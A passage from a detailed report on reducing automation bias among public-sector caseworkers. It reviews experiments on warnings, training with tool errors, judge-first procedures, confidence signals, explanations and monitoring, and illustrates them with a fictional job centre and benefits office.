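In the first row, wrong recommendations cause one standard deviation more doubt than right ones, and the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average doubt for right ones. The general warning lowers the threshold to 1.5. Specific information leaves the threshold at 2.5 but doubles the gap in doubt to two standard deviations.

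The general warning and the specific information help catch the same number of errors, but the warning leads to 54 more wrong decisions. Real instructions will probably have some of both effects.

A general warning can still be worthwhile when staff believe that the tool is never wrong or that they aren't allowed to overrule it. It may also help when a mistaken refusal does much more harm than a mistaken approval, because the agency may then accept more wrong overrules to catch more errors. But in that case the warning should cover only recommendations to refuse.

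### What a useful instruction tells staff

A useful instruction explains what the tool predicts, which facts it doesn't see, where it tends to be wrong and when the caseworker should overrule it. For the fictional job centre, it could be as short as this, with invented figures:

> The software uses a jobseeker's age, education, time out of work and interview answers to estimate how hard it will be for her to find work. It does not read scanned documents. When we checked 400 files last year, its most common mistake was to place people too low because of an illness they had recovered from. If someone gives illness as an obstacle, open the most recent medical document. If it shows that she can work, change the category. You do not need a supervisor's approval. Do not change the category only because of how she behaved in the interview.

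The first part keeps the clerk from mistaking what the score measures. For example, a Swedish caseworker who confuses how much a jobseeker needs help with how much they would benefit from a programme may think she is correcting an error when she is pursuing a different aim. The agency should decide which aim has priority and explain this in the instruction, so that caseworkers don't each have to decide.

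The list of missing facts is probably the most useful part, because it shows staff where they can have information that the tool lacks. The county in Colorado taught this with worked examples. The list should also mention information that the tool already uses. If a clerk doesn't know that the score includes time out of work, they may lower a jobseeker's category because of a long employment gap, and so count the same disadvantage twice.

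The agency needs evidence from its own cases to describe where the tool goes wrong. The developer can explain which data the software uses, but may not know how often local records are out of date. A blind second review of a sample of files can show which mistakes are common and how to recognise them. The agency should also tell staff where the tool performs well. If it is rarely wrong about people who have just lost their first job, caseworkers can spend less time on those files and more on jobseekers with medical problems.

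The rule for overruling the tool should name facts that a caseworker can check, such as a confirmed job offer, which proved to be a good reason to overrule in Sweden. An instruction to "use your professional judgement" lets her overrule the tool but gives no guidance on when to do so. The rule can't list every valid reason, so staff also need permission to act on other relevant facts that the tool lacks.

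Staff should be able to find the instruction when they need it. A note that appears only when someone cites illness as an obstacle is more useful than the same sentence on every screen, because it shows the clerk which files need attention. The agency can check that staff have understood the instruction by asking factual questions, such as whether the software reads scanned letters. Applying the instruction to a difficult file is a separate skill, which may require practice with cases where the tool is wrong.

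The instruction also has to change when the software does. If an update lets the tool read medical documents, a clerk who still follows the old advice will correct for a letter that the score already reflects.

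## Practice on cases where the tool is wrong

In error-exposure training, staff decide cases in which the tool is wrong and then learn what they missed. A clerk may already have read that the software ignores scanned letters. If he accepts the tool's wrong category in a practice file and then sees the letter he didn't open, he also learns that he can make this mistake himself.

Such a failure may lower his estimate of the tool's reliability. It also gives him a reason to open letters, which he can rehearse with each further practice file. The rehearsal probably matters more than the lower estimate, because Skitka's students already underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives.

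The most detailed evidence comes from a series of experiments by psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, using a simulated spacecraft. The task is very different from assessing a benefit claim, but the experiments compared people who had experienced a failure with people who had only been warned.

### Practice with missed alarms

Engineering students monitored a life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other values within set limits, while also doing two smaller tasks. Now and then a part failed, such as a leaking valve, and an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The aid was much like a benefits tool that flags files for a second look and also recommends decisions. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

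Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students and excluded one who ignored the procedure. The students first practised finding faults without the diagnostic aid. They then learned to use it, and the experimenters told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During this practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half. Students in the second group recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

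The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute shortly before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
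| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages for unreported faults come from only about ten people per group, but the gap at the first such fault is so large that chance probably doesn't explain it. Both groups had heard the warning, so the difference must come from the practice or the feedback that went with it.

By the second unreported fault, the students without this practice had caught up. Experiencing a real failure seems to have taught them what the others had learned in training. Caseworkers can't rely on learning this way, because the first real failure harms a claimant and the caseworker may never hear about it.

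Neither group was prepared for the wrong diagnosis of the last fault. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, even though the aid had missed two of the previous four faults. They had learned to watch for missing alarms but not to doubt a diagnosis. Students who caught the error had checked an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent among those who accepted the diagnosis. Checking diagnoses therefore seems to protect people from following wrong ones, but practice with missed alarms didn't make the students check more.

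### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that the aid could fail. But when no alarm was on, they checked the system no more than the others. The researchers hadn't planned this second comparison, so it is weaker evidence on its own, but it matches the result for missed alarms.

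Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) also reported, from an experiment with 24 participants, that experiencing failures of the aid in training made people check it more. It is less clear that this prevented errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 per cent of those participants followed a wrong diagnosis. That is only five people, so even a four-to-one split between the groups could easily be due to chance.

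An agency should therefore include every function of its tool in the training, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. A caseworker who has practised correcting wrong recommendations may still not look for double-counted income in a file the tool hasn't flagged. The experiments don't show how narrow the effect is within one function, so practice with ignored letters might or might not help staff notice an out-of-date address. The agency can find out by including in its tests some errors that the course didn't cover.

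The narrow effect also has an advantage, since the students didn't come to distrust the whole aid when one part of it failed. In the algorithm-aversion experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had to choose between a model and a human, whereas the Berlin students could keep the aid and check it. Training that gives caseworkers a specific check may carry less risk of algorithm aversion than training that only shows them failures.

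### How long one failure had an effect

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether one early failure of the aid still protected people from following a wrong diagnosis later. All 88 students had practised with a reliable aid and been told that it could be wrong. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

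| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported the same experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers don't count as separate evidence. The overall difference is only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.049 on an exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test the researchers used. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by a single person. The groups are too small to show whether the protection had faded or lasted.

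The students' checking gives more reason for optimism. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent for the others. This gap did not shrink significantly over time. But their trust, which fell sharply after the failure, slowly recovered. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one error.

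An agency would also want staff to think well of a good tool and still open the letter. But two hours is a short time, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects normally develop over months and years. They also don't report how often students who had seen a failure rejected correct diagnoses, so the experiment shows the benefit of the early failure but not its possible harm.

### Opening the letter without taking it in

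Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed to verify it, and the other five had opened them all. When the experimenters stopped the simulation at that moment and asked what the students had seen, four of those five couldn't report it correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, although the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

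Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It was even more common in their first experiment, where 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

Clerks who are taught only to open the letter could still glance at it and accept the tool's wrong category. Trainees should have to write down what the letter says before they decide. Their notes also help the trainer tell whether someone never found the evidence, misread it or thought the tool had already taken it into account.

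The simulator made learning easier than an office does. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red, so the student saw the error at once. The readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, and the students had already learned to find faults by themselves. In the first experiment, 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid identified the fault that misled 18 of the 42 students who had one. A new caseworker who can't yet decide a claim unaided has nothing to compare a recommendation with, so she should learn to decide claims herself before she practises catching the tool's errors.

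### Practice with a child welfare tool

The Berlin experiments had a right answer for every fault. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, studied practice in child maltreatment screening, where often nobody can be certain which decision was right. They therefore define good use of a tool by how people reach a decision. They call it "critical use" when a person weighs the tool's prediction against knowledge the tool lacks.

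In a randomised online experiment, people new to the work practised screening reports with the help of a tool. They could work through cases faster than in a real office, and no family suffered if they made a mistake. With practice, they came to disagree with the tool in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their explanations of their decisions showed that they had used the written account of each case, which the tool couldn't read, to learn when to rely on its prediction.

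This is closer to casework than a spacecraft simulator, and it suggests that people can learn to use information the tool lacks even when a case has no certain answer. But the participants were novices, not caseworkers, and novices can come to resemble experienced workers without catching errors. If experienced workers overrule a tool for poor reasons, novices who learn to imitate them will do the same.

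Experienced workers' decisions may not be a good standard for judging training. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline where a technical fault had affected the tool, found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating for the tool's errors. The Swedish results were consistent with this. An agency should therefore judge its course by the correct-overrule rate and the wrong-overrule rate, rather than by whether new staff decide as experienced staff do.

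*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, an earlier design paper by some of the same researchers (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022), reports that hotline staff in Allegheny County had little or no opportunity to learn about their tool or how to work with it. Staff were unsure how to combine its long-term predictions with their own assessment of a child's immediate safety.

The paper sketches two exercises. In one, staff decide real past cases with the tool's prediction in front of them and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the tool's score and see how close they were. Guessing scores could teach staff which facts the tool already uses, so that they don't count the same fact twice. It doesn't teach them to recognize when the score is wrong, since someone can predict a wrong score perfectly and still accept it. MIT News describes a technique that concentrates on recognizing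 errors, by introducing people to a model gradually so that they can see for themselves where it tends to be right or wrong.

### A half-day session for benefit caseworkers

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that recommends whether to grant a housing supplement and flags files for a second look. The tool is wrong in about one case in ten. A blind second review has found that it often relies on an old household record after someone has moved out, ignores scanned letters about reduced working hours, and fails to flag files in which the office has counted the same income twice. Staff can already decide claims without the tool.

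The trainer chooses closed files with these errors and prepares them the same way as the agency's test cases, but keeps the two sets separate. She also looks for files where the tool seems to have made one of these errors but is right.

| Time | What the caseworkers do |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Read a one-page instruction about the tool and answer factual questions on it |
| 65 minutes | Decide nine selected files, with an explanation after each |
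| 15 minutes | Take a break |
| 105 minutes | Decide thirty files with the tool's usual share of errors, with explanations after every ten |
| 20 minutes | Write down the checks they will use at work and compare them with the instruction |

The nine selected files include three for each type of error. In two of the three, the tool has made the error, and in the third it only appears to have. In that third file, for example, a letter might say a claimant's daughter plans to move out, while a later note says she stayed. The trainer tells everyone that she picked these files because they are difficult and that the tool is right far more often in their actual casework.

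In one file, the tool recommends refusing the supplement because the household earns too much. The household record includes the wages of an adult son, but a scanned tenancy agreement from the previous month shows that he now rents a flat in another town. The caseworker sees the recommendation, as she would at work, and can open any document. She makes her decision and writes down the fact that she based it on. The trainer tells her whether the tool was right only after she has done both.

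If the caseworker accepted the refusal without opening the agreement, the trainer shows her the agreement and explains that the tool takes its list of household members from a record that the office updates once a year. The caseworker then looks for the same kind of document in the next file. If her note shows that she read the agreement but thought the tool had already allowed for it, she needs to learn which records the tool uses rather than practise finding documents.

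She has to decide before she gets the answer because afterwards she may easily believe that she would have noticed the agreement anyway. Her recorded decision shows whether she did.

In the 30 files after the break, the tool makes three errors, one of each type, but the caseworkers don't know how many to expect. They have about two and a half minutes per file, which leaves ten minutes for discussion after each set of ten. The trainer discusses the right recommendations that people rejected as well as the wrong ones they accepted. Because 27 of the 30 recommendations are right, anyone who became too suspicious during the first nine files will probably discover it here.

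The office should compare the pace of this exercise with that of its ordinary work. If staff need two extra minutes to find a tenancy agreement and their normal schedule doesn't allow for that, they will have learned a check they can't carry out. People also tend to skip steps when checks are long. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed about 98 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, but only 91 per cent for the most complex ones.

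### How many errors to include

The tool is wrong in six of the nine selected files. Staff who took this as its normal error rate would overrule it far too often. This risk depends on how strong their evidence is in a particular case.

Let e be the tool's error rate, and let L be how many times more common a piece of evidence is among wrong recommendations than among right ones. When a caseworker finds this evidence in a file, the odds that the recommendation is wrong are

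odds = L × e / (1 − e)

The table compares weak and strong evidence when the true error rate is 10 per cent but a course has led staff to believe it is 30 per cent. The values of L are invented.

| Evidence in the file | L | Actual chance that the tool is wrong | Chance as staff see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant hesitates when asked who lives with her | 4 | 31% | 63% |
| A recent tenancy agreement in the son's name | 100 | 92% | 98% |

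With the weak evidence, staff who overestimate the error rate would think the tool was probably wrong and overrule it, and about seven in ten of these overrules would be mistaken. With the tenancy agreement, they would make the same decision whichever error rate they believed. A course can therefore include many cases where the tool is wrong without doing much harm, provided it teaches staff to look for decisive facts. If it instead encourages them to act on a vague feeling that something is wrong, it needs a realistic share of these cases, and even then may do more harm than good.

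A session can also include too few errors. If the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the trainer draws ten files at random, there is a 35 per cent chance that caseworkers will spend half an hour seeing only correct results. The trainer should therefore include errors deliberately. If the tool is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, thirty files at the realistic rate would contain fewer than one error on average. The session then needs a higher share of errors than staff will meet in real work, and the trainer should tell them the true rate before and after the exercise.

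No experiment has established what share of caseworkers' practice cases should contain a tool error. In the experiment with missed alarms, the aid failed on two of ten practice faults, which was enough to change what the students did an hour or more later. An office could start with a similar share and measure how often staff wrongly overrule the tool after the course. If they have begun to reject too many good recommendations, the office could put fewer tool errors in the practice cases.

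### Feedback when the right answer is uncertain

When a caseworker practises on old files, she can find out within minutes whether she decided correctly, which seldom happens in her daily work. But the answers used to check her decisions have to be right. Finding the right answer is fairly easy for the housing supplement, because the rules define whose income counts and the documents show who lives in the household.

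What happened later in a case doesn't show whether a predictive tool's recommendation was wrong, so it is a poor answer key for practice cases. If the trainer marks a low risk score as an error because the county placed the child in foster care a year later, trainees will learn to fear low scores instead of learning to recognise wrong ones.

Kawakami and colleagues see another problem with scoring staff against the outcome the tool predicts. Doing so assumes that staff should learn to act as the tool would, but a hotline worker has to decide whether a child is safe now, not whether the county will remove the child within two years. Kawakami and colleagues propose that staff help decide what the training should achieve and how to measure it before anyone designs the exercises.

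For predictive tools, feedback should be about the evidence in the file. The trainer can ask whether the trainee found the important fact, whether the tool had already used it, and whether it was a reason under the agency's rules to depart from the recommendation. Files that experienced assessors disagree about are useful for discussion, but the trainer shouldn't score the answers.

### Refreshers

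A caseworker who decides 20 files a day sees several hundred recommendations a month. Because most are right and she will probably miss some of the errors, the checks she learned may come to seem like a waste of time. The Berlin students kept checking for two hours, so an agency can't tell from their results whether its staff would keep checking for months.

A short refresher could consist of ten new files, two of them with wrong recommendations, followed by a discussion, and would take about 35 minutes. The agency might hold the first one after a month, but this interval is a guess. If a later test shows that staff still catch as many errors as they did right after the course, the agency can wait longer before the next refresher. If they catch fewer, it should shorten the interval or look for something in the daily work that discourages checking.

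The refresher should use new files, or staff may remember the tenancy agreement instead of the habit of looking for one. Like the written instruction, the refresher should change with the tool. If an update introduces errors in how the software calculates irregular wages, staff will need practice files that contain those errors.

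## Changing the steps of the decision

A clerk who has learned to open the doctor's letter still has to remember to do it months later, when he is busy. Changing the procedure or the screen makes the agency less dependent on his memory and also helps staff who never took the course. Most of these changes take extra time, and some that sound sensible have done little to improve final decisions in experiments.

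### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

A caseworker who sees the tool's recommendation before judging the case herself can anchor on it, because people tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Judging first also gives her a reason to read the file, and she notices when the tool disagrees with her.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) reports their two online experiments, which were modelled on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons. In the first, 150 Spanish participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw ratings that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI system's. These ratings fitted the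 statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other group took these steps in the reverse order.

In the third case, 66 per cent of the judge-first group gave the right answer before they saw the wrong rating, compared with 37 per cent of participants who had already seen it. But the advantage shrank once the judge-first group saw the rating too. When both groups had to confirm or change the rating, 43 per cent of the judge-first group and 34 per cent of the other group gave the right answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

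Few participants simply adopted the AI's answer. In the judge-first group, 10 of the 74 did so, and another 32 chose "medium". Some of those 32 were probably unsure from the start, because two of the seven statements in each case were ambiguous. Others seem to have compromised between their own view and the AI's. A clerk whose tool has three categories can compromise in the same way and still put the jobseeker in the wrong category.

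The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, three of them with wrong AI ratings. The group that judged before seeing the ratings again made better first judgements. When the statements pointed to innocence, this group put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the wrong rating. But after seeing the ratings, only 31 per cent of the judge-first group got all three wrongly rated cases right, against 30 per cent of the others.

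There is some evidence of a lasting benefit. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. This procedure may therefore help in some tasks, but an agency can't assume that people will keep a good first judgement after seeing a wrong recommendation.

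People may also stick to their first view when the tool is right. In another 2019 study that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction and could then revise their own, but did so in only a minority of cases. The researchers had told them that the computer was right 68 per cent of the time, so some of this caution was reasonable. With a more accurate tool, the same caution would lead to more avoidable errors.

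Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and caseworkers alone would be wrong in 200. If there are two possible decisions and the errors are unrelated, the tool and the caseworkers disagree in 260 cases. The tool is right in 180 of these and the caseworkers in 80. In another 20 cases both are wrong, and nobody notices because they agree.

| What happens when they disagree | Wrong decisions (of 1,000) |
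|---|---|
| The caseworker always keeps her first decision | 200 |
| She always accepts the recommendation | 100 |
| A colleague decides and is right four times in five | 72 |

The last row resembles a proposal by Agudo and colleagues to use AI for a second opinion and let another person or a committee examine disagreements. In this example, the colleague would have to look at more than a quarter of all cases.

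Having staff record their own decision before they see the tool's recommendation takes about as long as deciding without a tool, so an agency may want to do this for only some files. It shouldn't choose those files by what the tool recommends, because if the screen hid only recommendations to refuse, staff would soon learn what a hidden recommendation meant. Choosing a random tenth of files, or all claims of one type, would avoid this. Staff in a hurry may enter a guess just to reach the recommendation. The agency can detect this by checking the logs for first decisions entered before anyone had opened a document.

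### Pauses and advice on request

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. As Agudo and colleagues describe the experiment, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who had decided before seeing its suggestion did better and followed the suggestion less often than people who saw it immediately. But no group avoided the AI's errors completely.

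As a milder measure, an agency could hold the recommendation back for half a minute, or show it only when the caseworker asks for it. Neither requires her to commit to an answer first, so she has less reason to defend her initial view, but she also has less reason to form one and may spend the half-minute on other work.

Showing advice only when people ask for it doesn't prevent automation bias by itself. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians could choose whether to consult a language model, and the errors planted in its advice still misled them. The trial had no group that saw the advice automatically, so it can't show whether having the choice reduced the harm from those errors.

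A 30-second delay takes half an hour a day from a clerk who handles 60 people, and an eighth of a four-minute interview. Like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, it applies equally to right and wrong recommendations.

The agency could instead release the recommendation only after the caseworker has opened the document most likely to contradict it. This adds almost no work in files she would have read anyway. Since the Berlin students sometimes opened the right reading without taking it in, the screen could also require her to enter one fact from the document, such as the date from which the doctor declares the woman fit for work. This version still needs testing with seeded cases. It can't help with errors if the evidence is in a document that nobody thought to include in the rule.

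### Signals that differ from case to case

Staff can use a confidence signal to decide which recommendations to check more closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one with 72 physicians who had already completed AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

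A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, which was meant to give physicians realistic expectations. In addition, they saw a rating of the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different families. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes clinical trial details, gives the planned colour rules. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. A green light also came with a warning to stay careful.

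Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small or quite large. Physicians could earn up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis, but they also earned points for other parts of the answer, so the score doesn't measure how often they correctly overruled advice. A difference in average scores also can't show whether they became more likely to reject good advice. Because the group received both pieces of information together, the trial can't show which one helped.

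The signal may work less well for errors that a tool makes by itself. The researchers inserted the errors in their study deliberately, so other models reading the same case had a good chance of disagreeing with them. A tool's own errors often come from difficult cases or missing information, which can mislead several models in the same way. In the fictional job centre, three models that all ignored scanned letters could agree completely on the wrong category, and the clerk would see a green light.

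For casework, a simple rule that uses information the tool lacks may be more useful than the tool's confidence. The screen could mark any file with a medical document newer than the interview answers.

Suppose the mark appears on 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of 900 right ones. If a thorough check takes five minutes, checking the 150 marked files takes 12.5 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. But if staff stop checking unmarked files, they will miss the 40 wrong recommendations that have no mark, and the mark will have caused a new kind of omission error.

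The form of the signal may matter too. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, because people often struggle to use percentages. The physicians saw both a number and a colour, so their trial doesn't show which works better.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

An explanation of a recommendation could help a caseworker notice that the tool relied on an outdated fact, but it could also make a wrong recommendation sound convincing. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) cites earlier research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and other research in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice.

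Their own experiment involved 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. In each, the officers had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended either the place officers would normally prefer, according to earlier interviews with police, or the other one, with or without a short explanation. The table shows how much officers trusted the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

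| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched their professional judgement. The explanations had no significant effect, although a small one remains possible. This isn't surprising, since the explanations were plausible for both places and so didn't help officers work out which recommendation was better. After the robbery, for example, one place could be justified because robbers often flee by motorway, and the other because officers there would stop them from escaping into the next town.

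The scenarios had no known right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether officers could detect errors. It does suggest that an officer who resists advice contradicting her experience may correct a tool when it departs from good police judgement, but would be likely to miss errors that match her own mistaken beliefs.

Other research did use advice known to be wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 gave wrong suggestions on four of every 20 questions. On these questions, participants answered wrongly about 53 per cent of the time without AI, 71 per cent with the suggestion alone and 77 per cent when it came with written reasoning.

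The written reasoning also made participants less likely to reject correct suggestions. They therefore followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They spent about eleven seconds on each question, up from about six. Participants took about as long when the relevant words in the tutor's message were highlighted. The highlighting did not significantly increase over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either.

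Experience in the field doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and laypeople. Explanations that combined text and images increased the officers' trust but didn't lead to better decisions. Digital Health Insights describes a study of skin-lesion diagnosis in which primary care physicians and laypeople saw an AI prediction alone, with a written explanation or with images of similar conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, apparently about the same study, reports that both groups deferred more to AI recommendations they saw before forming their own view. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. An agency that uses explanations should therefore show them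 after the caseworker's first judgement.

Another approach is to have the tool give feedback on the user's own idea instead of making a recommendation. De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, tried this with 11 physicians and 10 medical students diagnosing and treating forearm fractures in children. They found no significant differences between physicians' and students' responses to the change, but with so few participants they could have missed even a substantial difference.

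An explanation is more likely to expose an error if the caseworker can compare it with the file. The sentence "Illness limits her chances of finding work" makes the wrong category sound sensible, whereas a list reading "Main obstacle: health, from interview on 3 March. Medical documents used: none" shows the caseworker where to look. Reading the list takes a few seconds, but the caseworker still has to open the letter in the file.

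### Reasons for overruling and reasons for agreeing

Many systems require a written reason when a caseworker overrules the tool but none when she agrees with it. This gives the agency a useful record of overrules, but it also makes agreeing less work than overruling, which matters most when she is in doubt.

Let q be the chance, as the caseworker sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Let V be the number of minutes of effort that a right decision is worth to her, and let r₁ and r₂ be the minutes she needs to justify overruling and agreeing. If there are only two possible decisions, she will overrule when

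qV − r₁ > (1 − q)V − r₂

which is the same as

q > 1/2 + (r₁ − r₂) / 2V

If accepting and overruling a recommendation take equally long to justify, a caseworker overrules it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. She has to be more certain if only overruling needs a reason. The table assumes that a right decision is worth ten minutes of her time and that she overrules 50 of 1,000 recommendations.

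| Rule | How sure she must be before overruling | Time spent writing, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Four-minute reason for overruling only | 70% | 3.3 hours |
| Four-minute reason for either decision | 50% | 67 hours |
| Half-minute reason for either decision | 50% | 8.3 hours |

Requiring a short reason for either agreeing or overruling removes the imbalance and adds a moderate amount of work. Requiring a short reason for agreeing but still a long one for overruling would hardly help, because the caseworker would still have to be 67.5 per cent sure that overruling was right.

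The field evidence doesn't show how strong this effect is. Polish and Swedish staff both had to justify at least some overrules, but they overruled at very different rates. With RisCanvi, a second person must validate any change to the risk level. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time, but many other things could explain this low rate.

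In their own experiments, participants had to make one more choice to change the AI's rating than to confirm it, yet most still did not confirm the wrong ratings. A small extra effort therefore doesn't necessarily stop people from overruling the AI, at least when no claimants are waiting.

Requiring reasons for both accepting and overruling a recommendation will achieve little if staff paste "I agree with the assessment" into every file. The agency should ask for a fact and its source, such as "tenancy agreement of 4 May shows son has moved out". Caseworkers who agree could instead select the document that best supports the recommendation. They should do this before the accept and overrule buttons become active, since people who write a reason after deciding may only be defending their decision. Reviewers can then check a sample of these facts against the files.

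### Monitoring instead of deciding

An agency can save the most time by letting the tool's recommendation stand unless a caseworker intervenes. She then monitors the tool instead of deciding each case. This works only if she intervenes in the right cases.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested monitoring with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. They chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or another person. The two were equally accurate, and participants knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other found it already filled in and could change it.

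Participants in the second group changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, but their changes made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't make changes.

They were also less likely to change the recommendations that most needed it, altering 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter and 64 per cent of the rest. Their changes to the least accurate quarter were smaller too, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others. Yet people who could make changes were more confident in their predictions, so asking staff whether they feel in control is a poor test of monitoring.

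Besides carelessness, a lack of information could also explain this result. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, including family background, favourite subject and career plans. A recommendation was very inaccurate when a student did much better or worse than these facts suggested, and nothing on the screen could reveal this. A clerk who has a doctor's letter that the software hasn't read is better placed to spot an error. The experiment shows what can happen when monitors have no extra information, so it provides little evidence of how well they would use it if they had it.

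In-Mind describes a similar pattern in baggage screening, medical diagnosis and other tasks. When a system is more accurate than people working alone, people who use it often do worse than the system by itself. In-Mind suggests that people underestimate accurate systems and want to contribute to the decision. If so, asking people who monitor a system to intervene more often could lead to worse decisions.

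A score can have little effect on decisions when experts judge the whole file and use the score as one piece of information. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, which came from one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even if the two models disagreed substantially.

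Arbitrary differences between the models therefore had little effect on the officers' decisions. But admissions decisions have no single right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers decided well. It also can't show that their role limited the effect of these differences, because the officers were experts with essays and references to read, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants were mostly students with nine facts.

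Before an agency moves caseworkers from making decisions to monitoring a tool's decisions, it should check whether they will still see information that the tool lacks. If the new process removes the interview or the scanned documents, caseworkers lose their best grounds for overruling the tool. The agency could have caseworkers monitor only straightforward claims and still make the full decision in cases with recent changes or conflicting documents.

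### The six changes compared

| Change | How it should work | Evidence | Setting tested | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The caseworker forms a view before the tool can influence it | Better first judgements, but no clear gain in final accuracy in two experiments | Online tests with laypeople | She gives up a right answer, or clings to a wrong one |
| Pauses and advice on request | A delay or an extra click interrupts automatic agreement | Planted errors still misled physicians when advice was optional; the effect of a pause alone is unclear | Written medical cases | She waits or clicks without checking anything |
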